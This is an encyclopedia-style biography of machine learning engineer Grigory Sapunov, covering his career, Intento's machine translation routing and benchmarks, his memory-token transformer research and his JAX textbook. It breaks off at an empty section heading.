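# Grigory Sapunov, machine learning engineer and co-founder of Intento

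## Who is Grigory Sapunov, and what did he do before Intento?

Grigory Sapunov (Russian: Григорий Сапунов) is a Russian machine learning engineer. He co-founded Intento in 2016 and is its chief technology officer. The company connects businesses to machine translation systems from many vendors and compares the systems' quality. Sapunov also reviews machine learning papers for Russian and English readers under the name Gonzo ML, and he wrote a book on JAX, a software library for building neural networks.

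In machine learning, a program works out its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a set of simple, connected arithmetic units whose connection strengths change during training. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write, translate and program.

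Most of the dates in Sapunov's early career come from The Org's *Grigory Sapunov*, a compiled profile on a website that publishes companies' staff charts. University and investor pages confirm parts of it. The evidence for much of the rest is biographies that Sapunov probably supplied himself.

### Education and the doctorate

Sapunov entered the Moscow Institute of Electronics and Mathematics in 1996 and earned an engineer's degree in computer science in 2002. According to The Org, he stayed on for doctoral study until 2006, working on speech recognition and genetic algorithms.

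Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. It is hard because pronunciation varies from person to person, and even from one sentence to the next, so a program cannot simply match a word against a stored recording. In the early 2000s most recognisers used statistical models of how one sound follows another. Neural networks became the main method only in the following decade.

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with random candidate solutions and scores each one. It then keeps the better candidates, combines parts of them, makes a few random changes and scores the new generation, repeating this until the scores stop improving. The method needs only a way to score candidates, so it is useful when nobody can calculate in advance which changes will improve a solution. A genetic algorithm could tune the settings of a speech recogniser, but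 it is uncertain whether Sapunov's thesis used one this way, since The Org gives neither the dissertation's title nor its defence date.

His English biographies are worded less cautiously. Heisenbug's 2020 speaker's note, *Grigory Sapunov*, credits him with a "PhD in Artificial Intelligence", as do the recruitment site Wellfound's *Intento* and his book publisher Manning's *Grigory Sapunov*. The Russian counterpart of a PhD is the candidate of sciences degree, which a postgraduate earns by defending a dissertation before an academic council. Its formal title names a broad branch of learning, such as technical sciences, and a narrower speciality. "In artificial intelligence" is therefore best read as a description of the subject for foreign readers. The description is fair, because speech recognition and genetic algorithms both fall under any ordinary definition of artificial intelligence.

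It is harder to establish whether Sapunov defended his dissertation. His four years of doctoral study don't prove that he did, because Russian postgraduates can complete the course without defending. The three matching biographies are not independent evidence, since their wording is very similar and Sapunov is the likely source for all of them.

### Yandex.News and the turn to deep learning

Sapunov is a former head of service development at Yandex.News, according to his biography from Heisenbug, a Russian software testing conference that had him as an invited expert in its 2020 Moscow season. Yandex.News was the news aggregator of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Its software gathered reports from many outlets, grouped those about the same event and ranked the results. His job title suggests he was responsible for the whole product, but the biography doesn't list what he built or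 changed there.

It also gives no dates for the Yandex job. The Org omits Yandex and starts his work history in 2013, so the job was probably before then. Heisenbug also listed about 15 years of experience in data analysis, artificial intelligence and machine learning. Counted back from 2020, those years reach his doctoral study, so the figure fits his timeline.

The same biography dates his work in deep learning from 2011, before the field drew wide attention in late 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a large margin. His record of courses suggests that this work began largely as study. The Org lists online courses in deep learning, machine learning, data science and bioinformatics between 2010 and 2014, including Udacity courses on self-driving cars and machine learning in 2011 and 2012. From 2011 to 2013 he also attended the School of Data Analysis,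 Yandex's advanced training programme, where his interest was bioinformatics, the use of computing on biological data such as DNA sequences.

### Start-ups and apps

Sapunov used online courses heavily for several years before going into the business himself. According to The Org, in 2013 he founded eclass, an online education platform, and co-founded CourseOn, a service for finding online courses. By then edX, Coursera, Udacity and others each had their own catalogue, and learners had to search them one by one. CourseOn addressed this problem, which Sapunov must have met as a student. The Org does not record how many people used either service or how long they lasted.

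He also spent a year as a data scientist and product manager at Stepik, a Russian platform where teachers publish online courses. Wellfound lists the job and its length, but not the year.

RoadAR is the best documented of the early products, although Sapunov's part in it is not well documented. It was a free phone app that read road signs through the camera and doubled as a dashboard video recorder. RWM Capital, the investment group behind it, described the app in *Mobile app RoadAR has become available for European, American and Australian drivers* (2015). A team of nine in Kazan made the app, and by July 2015 drivers in 60 countries could use it. It detected the more important signs, such as speed limits, bans on overtaking and "give way", and told the driver where each one applied. Because a restriction can end at the next crossroads, the app had to keep track of a sign after it had left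 the camera's view. It also recorded the speed, place, time and signs in force in the video file, as evidence in case of an accident.

An iPhone version followed in August 2015, as RWM Capital announced in *Mobile app RoadAR. Now available for iPhone* (2015). It could keep issuing warnings while the driver used another app. RoadAR came first in a comparison of video recorder apps by the website iPhones.ru, with full marks for its maps and its interaction with the driver, according to RWM Capital's *The company RoadAR won the battle of the DVRs*. The reviewers asked for a bigger record button because the existing one was hard to hit on a bumpy road. As an investor, RWM Capital had reason to pass on good reviews, but its account of what the app did is specific enough to trust.

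Heisenbug lists RoadAR among the projects in which Sapunov "participated" and describes it as neural network recognition of objects on the road. RWM Capital's July announcement quoted Eugeniy Nikolskiy as chief executive and co-founder and did not mention Sapunov. "Participated" is thus Sapunov's own description, and it does not specify whether he designed the recogniser, trained it or advised the people who did.

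The Org lists Sapunov as an adviser from 2016 to 2017 to Icon8, an app that applied neural network filters to pictures. Such filters often use style transfer, in which a network redraws a photograph in the style of a chosen painting while keeping its content recognisable. The Org also lists him as an invited data science expert at IBM's Watson research centre in 2015 and 2016, but includes no details of his work there.

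### Teaching

From 2015, Sapunov was chief knowledge architect and lecturer at New Professions Lab, a training school, where he taught courses on deep learning and big data. He was still teaching there when he co-founded Intento in 2016. The Org dates the job to 2015–2018, while Wellfound lists ten years. Both may be counting from the same start date, since Wellfound also lists nine years at Intento, which would put his start at the school in about 2015. Most likely nobody entered an end date on Wellfound and the total kept growing, so the shorter span is safer.

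Companies also hired him to teach their staff. According to The Org, he was a visiting lecturer on the Data-MBA programme of the mobile operator Beeline Russia from 2016 to 2018, and at the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, from 2016 to 2017.

Sapunov's teaching at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, is better documented. The Org lists him as lecturing there on "Deep Learning for Biology" from 2017 to 2020. HSE's own course record, *Data Analysis in Biomedicine*, names him as the instructor of a compulsory course for second-year master's students in 2019/2020, taught remotely in Russian with 56 contact hours. This confirms the last year of that period, but under a different title, so he may have taught two courses or one whose name changed.

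HSE's website also has Sapunov's *Deep Learning*, a set of introductory lecture slides from May 2017. He begins with a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its output. If that function is the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, the neuron is mathematically equivalent to logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A network with more than one layer between input and output is more powerful because it can build features out of simpler ones, such as shapes out of edges.

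Training means finding good weights. The programmer picks a loss function, a measure of how far the network's answers fall from the right ones, and the computer then repeats a short cycle. It takes a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient *g* (the direction in which the loss grows fastest) and moves the weights *W* a little the opposite way:

*W* = *W* − *ηg*

Here *η* is the learning rate, or step size. If it is too large, training never settles, and if it is too small, training is slow. Back-propagation calculates *g* by working backwards from the error at the output to the contribution of each weight. Gradient descent needs a differentiable loss function, which it uses to calculate the direction of each step, whereas the genetic algorithms of his doctoral years have to try variations and see which work better.

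Sapunov told his students that, until a few years earlier, programmers had worked out the derivatives for every layer of a network by hand and then checked them numerically, and mistakes were common. By 2017, software libraries did this automatically. He also pointed to growth in accuracy, network size, data and computing power. By his figures, a consumer graphics card performed about 8 trillion operations a second, at least 40 times as many as a desktop processor, which managed 0.1 to 0.2 trillion.

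One example in the slides shows why image recognition uses convolutional networks. A network with three layers of 100 neurons has to sort black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels into ten classes. If every neuron connects to everything in the layer before it, the network needs about a million weights, nearly all of them in the first layer (10,000 pixels times 100 neurons). A convolutional network slides small filters, here 5 by 5 pixels, across the whole picture. Each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it can detect its feature anywhere in the picture, and the first layer needs only 2,500 weights. The reduction for the whole network is smaller, to about 650,000 weights, because each filter in the later layers takes input from all 100 outputs of the layer before. The difference between the two networks grows with larger pictures.

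Much of this material is standard, and he links repeatedly to the notes of a well-known Stanford University course. The examples are more distinctive because so many come from medicine and genetics. One is a skin cancer classifier built from a Google network that had already learned from 1.28 million everyday photographs. Its makers trained the network further on 129,450 images of skin lesions covering 2,032 diseases, which they divided into 757 fine classes for training. To get the probability of a broader diagnosis, such as any malignant growth of pigment cells, they added up the probabilities of the fine classes within it. Other examples include a network that finds dividing cells in images of breast tissue, one that reads regulatory signals in DNA, and one that identifies genetic variants from sequencing data.

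### Atlas Biomed and the life sciences

Sapunov's interest in biology runs from the bioinformatics he studied in 2011 through the HSE lectures. *Grigory Sapunov, Intento*, an author's note on the technology news site VentureBeat, lists his interests as data science and life sciences. His interest in biology led to a seat on the scientific advisory board of Atlas Biomed, a company that sold genetic and gut bacteria tests to consumers. According to The Org, he joined the board in 2019 to help the company use advances in artificial intelligence. The profile does not mention any particular test or method he worked on.

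## What does Intento do, and what has Sapunov built there?

Intento's customers can translate text with machine translation software from many vendors through one application programming interface (API). An API is a fixed set of commands that one program uses to request work from another.

### Founding and funding

Sapunov co-founded Intento with Konstantin Savenkov, its chief executive, who has a doctorate in computer science from Lomonosov Moscow State University. Savenkov left academia in 2010 to lead research at the music streaming service Zvooq, and later became chief operating officer of the e-book service Bookmate. While he was there, Bookmate grew from 20 people in one market to 90 people in 15 markets and broke even, according to SpeakerHub's *Konstantin Savenkov*, a speaker's biography. Sapunov came to Intento with experience in deep learning and five years at Yandex, according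 to RUSSOFT's *Russian-founded Intento secures $3 million in Silicon Valley* (2020).

Their first product, in 2016, was a search engine for messaging apps. It indexed public channels and chatbots in Telegram, Viber and other services that ordinary search engines mostly ignored. After what SpeakerHub calls "a couple of pivots", the business became a service for evaluating and using other companies' AI systems. Intento gives 2017 as its launch date on its team page, probably meaning the newer service.

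According to The Org, Sapunov went through SkyDeck, the University of California, Berkeley's startup accelerator, in 2017 and 2018. SkyDeck's investment fund was one of three investors that provided Intento's first $1.3 million.

In 2018 Intento was still targeting small and medium-sized businesses, according to FBK's *Konstantin Savenkov*, a conference biography. Early in 2019 it turned to large enterprises, which had more software to connect and, according to Savenkov, were struggling to use AI. Several good deals followed, while Savenkov spent half his time on sales. In July 2020 the investment firm Flint Capital led a $3 million seed round, and Savenkov put annual recurring revenue at more than $1.6 million. Intento then had about 30 clients, according to *Machine Translation Curation Company Intento Raises USD 3 Million Seed Capital* in Slator, a language-industry trade publication.

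Somersault Ventures led a further $8 million round in 2023. This brought Intento's total funding to $12.3 million, and the company had over 40 enterprise customers by then, according to Slator's *Intento Funding*. MultiLingual's *Intento Secures $8M in Series A Funding* reported that the money was for sales, marketing and a new version of the platform. By November 2026 Intento had more than 60 enterprise customers, as Sapunov wrote in *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (2026). The customers it has named include the sandwich chain Subway and Procore, which makes construction software.

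### Why a company would want a go-between

Intento tracked 103 machine translation vendors in 2025, according to *It's not about the MT engine anymore* by Daria Sinitsyna (2025), the company's lead computational linguist. Each vendor has its own API, with its own login method, size limits and list of languages, so a programmer who has connected a help desk to one vendor must redo much of the work to connect it to another.

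The connections also need upkeep. In spring 2019 Intento warned customers about changes at three vendors. Google had a new version of its API in public testing, and Microsoft was going to switch off an old one on 30 April. Yandex had launched a version in January and deprecated it in February. A company connected directly to all three had three sets of changes to deal with, while Intento's customers didn't need to change their software because Intento's API stayed the same.

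Quality is the other difficulty, because no engine is best at everything. According to a company release carried by the news agency AAP, Intento's 2023 benchmark compared 37 engines across 22 language pairs and nine subject areas, and 23 of the engines were among the best for at least one combination. Few vendors reached the top level in Arabic, Japanese or Ukrainian. Legal and IT texts also required a careful choice of vendor.

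### One request, there and back

A request usually starts inside software the customer already uses. Intento has connectors for Salesforce, Zendesk, ServiceNow, Jira and Microsoft Office, and for the specialist programs translators use. The connector sends Intento the text, the target language and a key that identifies the customer. It can also specify an engine. If it doesn't, Intento chooses one, a feature the company calls smart routing.

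By default, the router picks the system with the best expected ratio of price to performance, according to Intento's *API User Manual*. It uses benchmark results and records of past use, including how much human editors had to correct earlier translations. It extrapolates for language pairs outside the benchmark. Customers can ask for a different rule, such as the highest quality. Intento limits the choice to stable commercial systems that keep customers' text confidential and cost less than $25 per million characters.

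Intento then passes the text to the chosen vendor. It splits a large job into chunks, makes several calls and puts the results back together in order. In a worked example for programmers, Intento sends two English fragments, 37 characters in all, for translation into Spanish. The router picks Amazon Translate, which takes about 0.12 seconds. Because large jobs take longer, the customer's software first receives a job number and then checks about once a second until the translation is ready. The reply includes the name of the engine used.

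If the chosen engine fails, the customer normally gets an error message. If the customer has turned on failover, Intento tries another engine, chosen by its routing rule or from the customer's own list. Customers can pay for most translation through Intento or use their own account with the vendor. Intento does not keep the text in its logs unless the customer asks it to, usually to track down a fault. The result of a large job, however, stays available to the customer for 30 days.

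### How the benchmark measures quality

A cheap way to score a translation is to have software compare it with a human one. BLEU, the best-known measure, counts the short runs of words that the two share. COMET, a newer one, uses a neural network trained on human judgements of quality. Such measures usually score one sentence at a time, so they can miss inconsistencies across a business document. For example, a manual may use different names for the same part on different pages, even though each sentence is acceptable on its own.

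In 2025, Intento stopped scoring translations sentence by sentence and instead judged whole texts on general quality, terminology, tone of voice, formatting (keeping the tags that mark such things as links and bold type) and consistency (Intento, 2025). For the leading systems, expert linguists compared the output with professional human translations, according to Intento's *The State of Translation Automation 2025* (2025).

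The 2025 edition covered 46 translation engines and language models but 80 "solutions", because Intento tested systems both as sold and after customisation. With seven texts in 11 language pairs, that makes 6,160 translations, consistent with the "6,000+" that Sinitsyna reported. Intento customised the models without retraining them, using methods that included written instructions about tone and a glossary lookup. The lookup finds the customer's preferred terms for the text and adds them to the model's instructions.

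Systems as sold averaged 10 to 15 errors per text, while customised ones had none to two, a reduction of at least 80 per cent. Sinitsyna also gives a range of 60 to 90 per cent for models with better instructions and glossaries, but the two figures may cover different sets of solutions. Language models made up 89 per cent of the top performers, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Reviewers often could not tell AI translations from human ones, and sometimes rated the AI translations higher.

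The best average result came from a team of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools. One agent translates, another reviews the draft against the customer's requirements, and a third corrects it. The team was rated "best" in nine of the 11 language pairs, but it had to be adjusted separately for each language. Savenkov said this engineering work was limiting such systems to very large jobs.

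The latest edition, the 2026 *State of Translation Automation* report, is much broader. It covers 57 models from 37 vendors in 100 languages, according to Sapunov. Intento's 16 October release (2026) gives the number of solutions as 229, or about four set-ups per model if Intento counted as it did in 2025.

### Ranking engines and selling access to them

Intento uses its rankings to decide where to send customers' requests, so a high ranking can bring a vendor business. Matecat, a translation software company and Intento partner, describes Intento's help in choosing models as "unbiased towards any particular vendor". This is believable for outside vendors, because customers can name their own engine and pay its vendor directly, and if Intento favoured a poor engine, the people correcting its translations would soon notice.

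The broader conclusions deserve more suspicion because they tend to suit Intento. If one engine were best for every language and subject, few companies would need a router. In 2025 the main message was that customers must customise their systems, which is a service Intento sells. The message may still be right, since 10 errors in a text is a lot.

The agent team's result is harder to judge because the system was Intento's own. Sinitsyna calls it "our multi-agent solution", and Savenkov said it had come out on top "as expected". Using expert linguists as judges adds some credibility, but Intento ran the test, set the quality requirements and entered a system designed to meet them. The nine wins out of 11 are best treated as a vendor's claim about its product until someone else repeats the test.

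The benchmark is a good way to shortlist outside engines, but it can't replace a trial on the customer's own documents. Intento found that rankings on private data sometimes differed from those on the public texts in its report, and it adjusts its routing accordingly.

### Sapunov's engineering

Sapunov wrote the first version of the platform by hand about ten years ago. Other engineers have since added a lot of code that he hasn't read, but some of his code still runs in the core. The company's team page lists him as leading research and development.

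His best documented recent work at Intento is a translation server for language models, which he built in spring 2025. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. DeepL, a translation vendor with its own MCP server, compares the protocol to USB because a developer builds one standard connector instead of a different one for each pair of programs.

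The server gives a language model a tool named "translate". When a user asks for a translation, the model can call the tool with the text and the target language. The server sends these to Intento's API and returns the result to the model. If the model leaves out the source language, Intento detects it. The server also fetches a current list of languages and their codes, so the model can look up the code for Spanish instead of guessing it. Intento says the server uses a short built-in list if the current one is unavailable.

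Sapunov decided "on principle" not to write a single line of the server by hand. He used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and recalls also using OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude a little. This was a favourable test for the models because the program was small and new and had one clear purpose. It also ran on the user's own computer, so it didn't have to serve many customers at once.

A customer then asked for a version that ran as a web service, and Sapunov had rebuilt the server by December 2025. Logging, monitoring, security, error handling and the other needs of a public service added more code than everything else combined, including the change in how the server communicated. He used Cursor and Codex again, this time with Spec Kit, a set of tools for writing a detailed specification before the code. He has since stopped using Spec Kit on the project, but he and the other developers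 now working on it have kept the practices it introduced: writing readable specifications, writing tests before code, and recording the reasons for design decisions.

The older platform was much harder for AI to work on. Sapunov tried several times during 2025 to have models work on it, but they got even small features and bug fixes wrong. The platform consists of many services in separate repositories, and the models had little information about how the services depended on each other. In such a system, a change that looks correct in one file can break another service.

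At the time he blamed the age of the code, since models were better at new projects ("greenfield") than at existing systems ("brownfield"). He later decided that the real problem was missing context, which "lived in people's heads, not anywhere a model could reach". A long-serving engineer may remember why a strange-looking check exists and which service relies on it, but a model can use that information only if it is in the code or someone provides it.

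The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from his colleagues. In 2025, engineers who worked in the old code every day could get useful results by supplying the context themselves, while he, unfamiliar with much of it, could not. Both were working with the same old code, so its age doesn't explain the difference. His new server also fits the explanation, because its specifications and design decisions were written down beside the code, although it was also a far smaller program.

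Intento's programmers changed how they worked soon afterwards. According to the title of Sapunov's post of 4 November 2026, nobody at the company wrote code by hand any more. He estimated that six months earlier people had still written "a very noticeable, probably the larger, part" of the company's code by hand.

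## What has he contributed to machine learning research?

Since his doctoral work on speech recognition and genetic algorithms, Sapunov has mainly researched one small addition to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. The addition is a handful of spare vectors that the network can use as working space. He helped introduce it in 2020, and in 2026 he wrote a solo paper about a kind of transformer that fails without it.

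### Transformers and attention

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Its layers then update all the vectors, one layer after another.

Each layer begins with attention, the step in which every token can draw on every other. The layer calculates three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens. The closer the match with a key, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into the first token's vector. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" this way. A layer has several attention heads, which make such comparisons side by side with different learned weights. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. If *X* stands for the vectors entering the layer and *H* for those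 leaving it, then:

*A* = LN(*X* + MH(*X*, *X*, *X*))

*H* = LN(*A* + FF(*A*))

MH is the attention step, and the three terms in its brackets supply the queries, keys and values. FF is the small network, and LN rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range.

In this design, a fact about the whole text, such as its subject, has to share space with details about single words. In *Memory Transformer* (2020), Mikhail Burtsev, Anton Peganov, Yuri Kuratov and Sapunov argued that this blurs the fact and makes it harder to access. Sapunov's three coauthors worked at the same laboratory of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

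### Memory Transformer

To fix this, they added memory tokens, which are extra learned vectors placed before the input that don't stand for any word. Training sets each memory token's starting value, which is the same for every text, and the layers then update it along with the text's vectors. With *n* tokens of text and *m* memory tokens, each layer processes *n* + *m* vectors, and the rest of the design is unchanged.

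Sapunov and his co-authors tested this on German-to-English translation, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. Averaged over three runs, a six-layer transformer scored 24.65 without memory, 25.07 with 10 memory tokens and 25.58 with 20. They called the gain "modest but solid", which is fair. They also concluded that quality rises with the size of the memory, but only the six-layer results support this. A four-layer transformer improved from 19.01 to 19.17 with five memory tokens and did no better with 10 or 20.

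To test whether the trained network used its memory, Sapunov and his co-authors removed the memory tokens after training. The 20-token network's translation score fell from 25.58 to 3.87. Adding 10 more tokens instead lowered it to 7.51. The trained network clearly relied on having the amount of memory it was trained with, but good translation didn't require memory, since the same design trained without any had reached 24.65.

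Another version forced all information to pass through the memory. The memory tokens could draw on the whole text, but the words could draw only on the memory tokens, so the words' queries were matched with keys and values from memory alone. With 20 memory tokens, the small network scored 10.41, against 19.01 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Having too few memory tokens was probably not the main cause, because a version with 10 did slightly better (11.20) and learned faster. The researchers thought the difficulty of training mattered more, as this design had twice as many layers in the part that reads the German. When they stopped updating the words there and left all the processing to the memory tokens, the score rose to 16.45.

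They added memory to BERT, a language model from Google, and got mixed results on a set of language tests. With five memory tokens, the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 65.0 to 68.0. But every version with memory did worse than plain BERT at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

The attention patterns suggest how the translation network used the extra space. In the early layers, memory tokens drew heavily on selected German words, in effect writing to memory. The middle layers mostly combined memory tokens with one another, and the layers that produce the English drew on the result. The network learned this sequence in training.

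Researchers have since used the same mechanism for other purposes. In 2022 Burtsev and Kuratov, with Aydar Bulatov but without Sapunov, published the Recurrent Memory Transformer. It reads a long text in segments and passes the memory tokens from one segment to the next, so it can carry information across more text than the network could normally read at once. In 2024 Timothée Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, which they called registers, to transformers that process images. They had noticed that these networks reused the vectors of plain background areas for internal calculations. The registers gave the networks a separate place for those calculations and made the attention patterns less noisy. Sapunov regards registers as an independent rediscovery, which makes them good evidence for the idea but not for the influence of the 2020 paper.

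### One layer, many passes

An ordinary transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies a single layer repeatedly, each time to the output of the previous pass. The network stores only one layer's weights and can use more passes on harder problems. In *Recursion strikes back*, a post about such designs, Sapunov adds that repetition is also attractive in theory because it brings a network closer to universal computation, the ability to carry out any program.

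In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) added memory tokens to this design. Without them, one set of vectors has to hold both the information the network must keep and the temporary results of each pass. His network was tiny, with 3.2 million weights, and could make up to 18 passes.

He tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles with only 17 to 24 of the 81 digits given. The network trained on 3.83 million puzzles and had to fill in all 81 cells together. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was right.

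Without memory tokens, the network solved 2.5% of the test puzzles. With 8, 16 or 32, it solved about 57%. Each figure is the average of three runs, which agreed closely. With four tokens, two runs reached about 56% and the third only 5.4%. With 64, one of the three runs also failed, solving only 4.5%. Sapunov attributes the upper limit to dilution, with attention spread too thinly across so many memory tokens.

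On one puzzle with 23 given digits, the network had 31 cells correct after the first pass. Later passes raised this to 53, 60 and 74 before the network solved the puzzle. On a harder puzzle with 60 blanks, it had only 43 cells correct after all 18 passes.

As in 2020, the attention heads took on different roles. In one head, about a third of the cells' attention went to memory. In two others, almost none did, and the attention patterns matched the rows, columns and boxes of the puzzle. A network that had failed to learn had no such structure.

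### When to stop

The number of passes isn't fixed in advance. Sapunov used adaptive computation time, a method that Alex Graves published in 2016. After each pass, a small component called the router calculates a stopping probability *p* for each token from its vector *h*:

*p* = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1, *W* is a set of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant called the bias. The model adds up the probabilities from pass to pass and stops working on a token when the total reaches 1. The output is a weighted average of the token's vectors from all the passes. Each vector's weight is the *p* of its pass, except for the last vector, which gets what remains of 1.

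Early in training, *W* · *h* is close to zero, so *p* depends almost entirely on the bias. The usual starting bias of 0 makes *p* about 0.5, so the total reaches 1 and computation stops after two passes. Graves recommended a bias of 1 to avoid very long calculations early on, which makes *p* about 0.73 and also stops computation after two passes. Sapunov started at −3 instead, which makes *p* about 0.05. Eighteen passes then add up to only about 0.85, so all of them run.

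This matters because a network that starts with two passes may never learn to use more, even if more would help. Nine of the 13 runs with the usual start failed. Sapunov writes that the usual start causes "the majority of training runs to fail", but three of the nine had no memory tokens, and such networks fail with either start. Excluding those three leaves six failures in 10 runs, a smaller majority. The evidence for his remedy is stronger than the evidence for how common the problem is, because all six of those set-ups succeeded when he repeated them with a bias of −3, solving between 54% and 58% of puzzles.

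It is less certain why the remedy works. In four later runs with the new start, the average fell from 18 passes to between five and seven within about 10 training steps, and only later climbed again. The runs that failed with the usual start had settled in the same range. So the new bias seems to make this shallow range easier to escape, and doesn't simply keep the network at full depth until it has learned to use it. The experiments don't establish how the bias makes escape easier.

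The main result is also open to doubt because the networks without memory may have failed partly by stopping early. Even with the new start, they averaged only 7.8 passes, while those with 8 to 32 memory tokens averaged 17 or more. Forcing a memory-free network to make all 18 passes would settle this. Sapunov states that networks without memory failed in every depth setting he tried, but he gives fixed-depth scores only for networks with 16 memory tokens.

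### Trading memory for depth

Sapunov's other main claim is that memory and depth can partly replace each other. To test this, he added a small penalty for each pass so that training favored stopping early. When he applied the penalty at full strength from the start, one network averaged 3.7 passes and solved only 3.8% of puzzles. When he phased it in over the first 20,000 training steps, it reduced the number of passes by about a third with no loss of accuracy.

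He then varied the number of memory tokens *T* with the penalty in place. Each of the 81 cells is also a token, so the amount of computation is roughly (*T* + 81) × the average number of passes. For *T* = 8, this is 89 × 11.60, or 1,032 token-steps.

| Memory tokens | Mean passes | Puzzles solved | Token-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 57.1% | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.50 | 58.0% | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.29 | 56.9% | 1,163 |
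| 64 | 8.25 | 54.9% | 1,196 |

Raising the number of memory tokens from 8 to 64 cut the number of passes by more than a quarter but increased the total work by 16%. The change could still save time, because a chip can process many tokens at once but must run the passes one after another.

The evidence for the exchange is thin, though. Each row is a single run, and the step from 8 to 16 tokens saved only a tenth of a pass. The largest saving, at 64 tokens, came with a small loss of accuracy. That run also used half the batch size because the chip ran out of memory, so the number of memory tokens wasn't the only change. Without the penalty, one network with 32 memory tokens still used all 18 passes.

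Sapunov also compared adaptive stopping with a fixed 18 passes, using 16 memory tokens in both cases. The three adaptive runs solved 56.5% to 57.7% of puzzles. The fixed runs solved 44.9%, 52.0% and 63.4%, so they were much less consistent but included the best run. Sapunov thinks the adaptive runs were more consistent because the adaptive method averages the results of all its passes, while the fixed method uses only the last. This is plausible, because these adaptive networks made about 17 passes on average, so early stopping can't have made much difference. If he is right, a fixed-depth network that averaged the results of its passes would be just as consistent, which would be easy to test.

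Running a network for more passes after training also improved accuracy. A network trained with the penalty and a limit of 18 passes solved 66% of puzzles when Sapunov let it run for 36. He counts this as a gain of 14 points, because the same network solved 52% at 18 passes. The gain is about nine points when measured from the 57% that such networks averaged in the main tests. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 64%, by the end of a 64-pass run.

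### How far the result reaches

The 57% also depended on millions of examples. When Sapunov trained the network on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 altered versions, it learned the training puzzles almost perfectly but solved only 6% to 8% of new ones. Under the same conditions, a version of Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's rival design, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached 87.4% without attention. The version with attention, a closer match to Sapunov's network, scored 74.7%.

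The rival model has no memory tokens like Sapunov's. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, each with a vector for every cell, and improves both over many rounds. Sapunov had reviewed it in October 2025, along with its larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which also solves these puzzles without memory tokens. His paper therefore claims only that his single-layer design needs memory tokens, not that repeating networks in general do.

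He also proposes, more broadly, that every successful repeating network has some way to make up for the limited room in its vectors, such as memory tokens or the rival's working notes. But he also counts having enough weights and a great deal of training data, which makes it hard to think of a successful network that would contradict him. His predictions are more useful because they could turn out wrong. For example, he expects wider networks, with longer vectors, to need fewer memory tokens, and the Tiny Recursive Model to improve if someone adds memory tokens to it.

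Other groups have also combined repetition with memory. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a language model in which each layer can repeat its calculation. With 12 layers, it beat an ordinary 36-layer model by 6.4% on mathematics for the same amount of computing. Repetition did little for everyday knowledge, where added memory banks nearly closed the gap. Sapunov cites this work as support, but its memory banks store facts learned in training and stay the same during use, while his memory tokens change with every pass over a puzzle. The work is parallel to his and doesn't build on it.

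### Research with AI as the programmer

Language models wrote the code for the 2026 paper in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, and Sapunov ran the experiments from there on TPUs, Google's AI chips. He describes his own part as coming up with ideas, choosing which to pursue, reviewing plans and results, and correcting course. He has published the code, so other researchers can check the models' work as well as his.

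He had first tried this way of working in January 2025, in a project for an AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot. The project was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude built a transformer and the tools for examining it, and he fixed only small things. Some of the tools displayed the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce. Others made interventions, changing something inside the network to see how its output responds. Removing the memory tokens in 2020 was the same type of experiment. He titled his account of the project "Not all layers are equal", which suggests that he was comparing how much different layers contribute.

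By April 2026 his main bottleneck had shifted from programming to getting access to TPUs, which were almost fully booked, especially the newer ones.

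## What does he write, and what has he argued about AI?

Sapunov published a textbook in 2024 on JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and the code for his 2026 paper uses JAX. Most of his writing is about other people's research. He has also made a forecast about his own profession, and enough time has passed to check it.

### The JAX book

Roy Frostig, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, created JAX with a few colleagues in 2017, according to his home page, *Roy Frostig*. One of its main uses is automatic differentiation, which gets the derivatives needed for training from the program's own code. Take a small function:

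*f*(*x*) = (3*x* + 1)²

To compute f(*x*) = (3*x* + 1)² at *x* = 2, the program calculates 3*x* + 1 = 7 and squares it to get 49. JAX has a rule for the derivative of each simple step. Here, 3*x* + 1 grows 3 times as fast as *x*, and its square grows 2 × 7 = 14 times as fast as 3*x* + 1. Multiplying the two rates gives the derivative, 42. The programmer only has to write grad(f)(2.0).

A cruder way is to change *x* from 2 to 2.001 and divide the change in *f* by 0.001, which gives 42.009. This is slightly wrong, and a network with millions of weights would need a separate trial for each one. JAX instead works backwards through the steps once to get the derivatives for all the weights. grad(f) is itself a function, so the programmer can differentiate it again, which gives 18.

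*Deep Learning with JAX* came out in September 2024 and has 408 pages. According to its publisher, Manning, readers build an image classifier and an image filter application, and learn to spread calculations across a cluster of TPUs. The book also teaches the functional style of programming that JAX is designed for, in which a function's result depends only on its inputs and the function changes nothing outside itself. For example, a function that needs random numbers must receive the starting value for them as an input. This style lets JAX safely differentiate a function, run it on many inputs at once or divide the work among several chips.

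### Google Developer Expert

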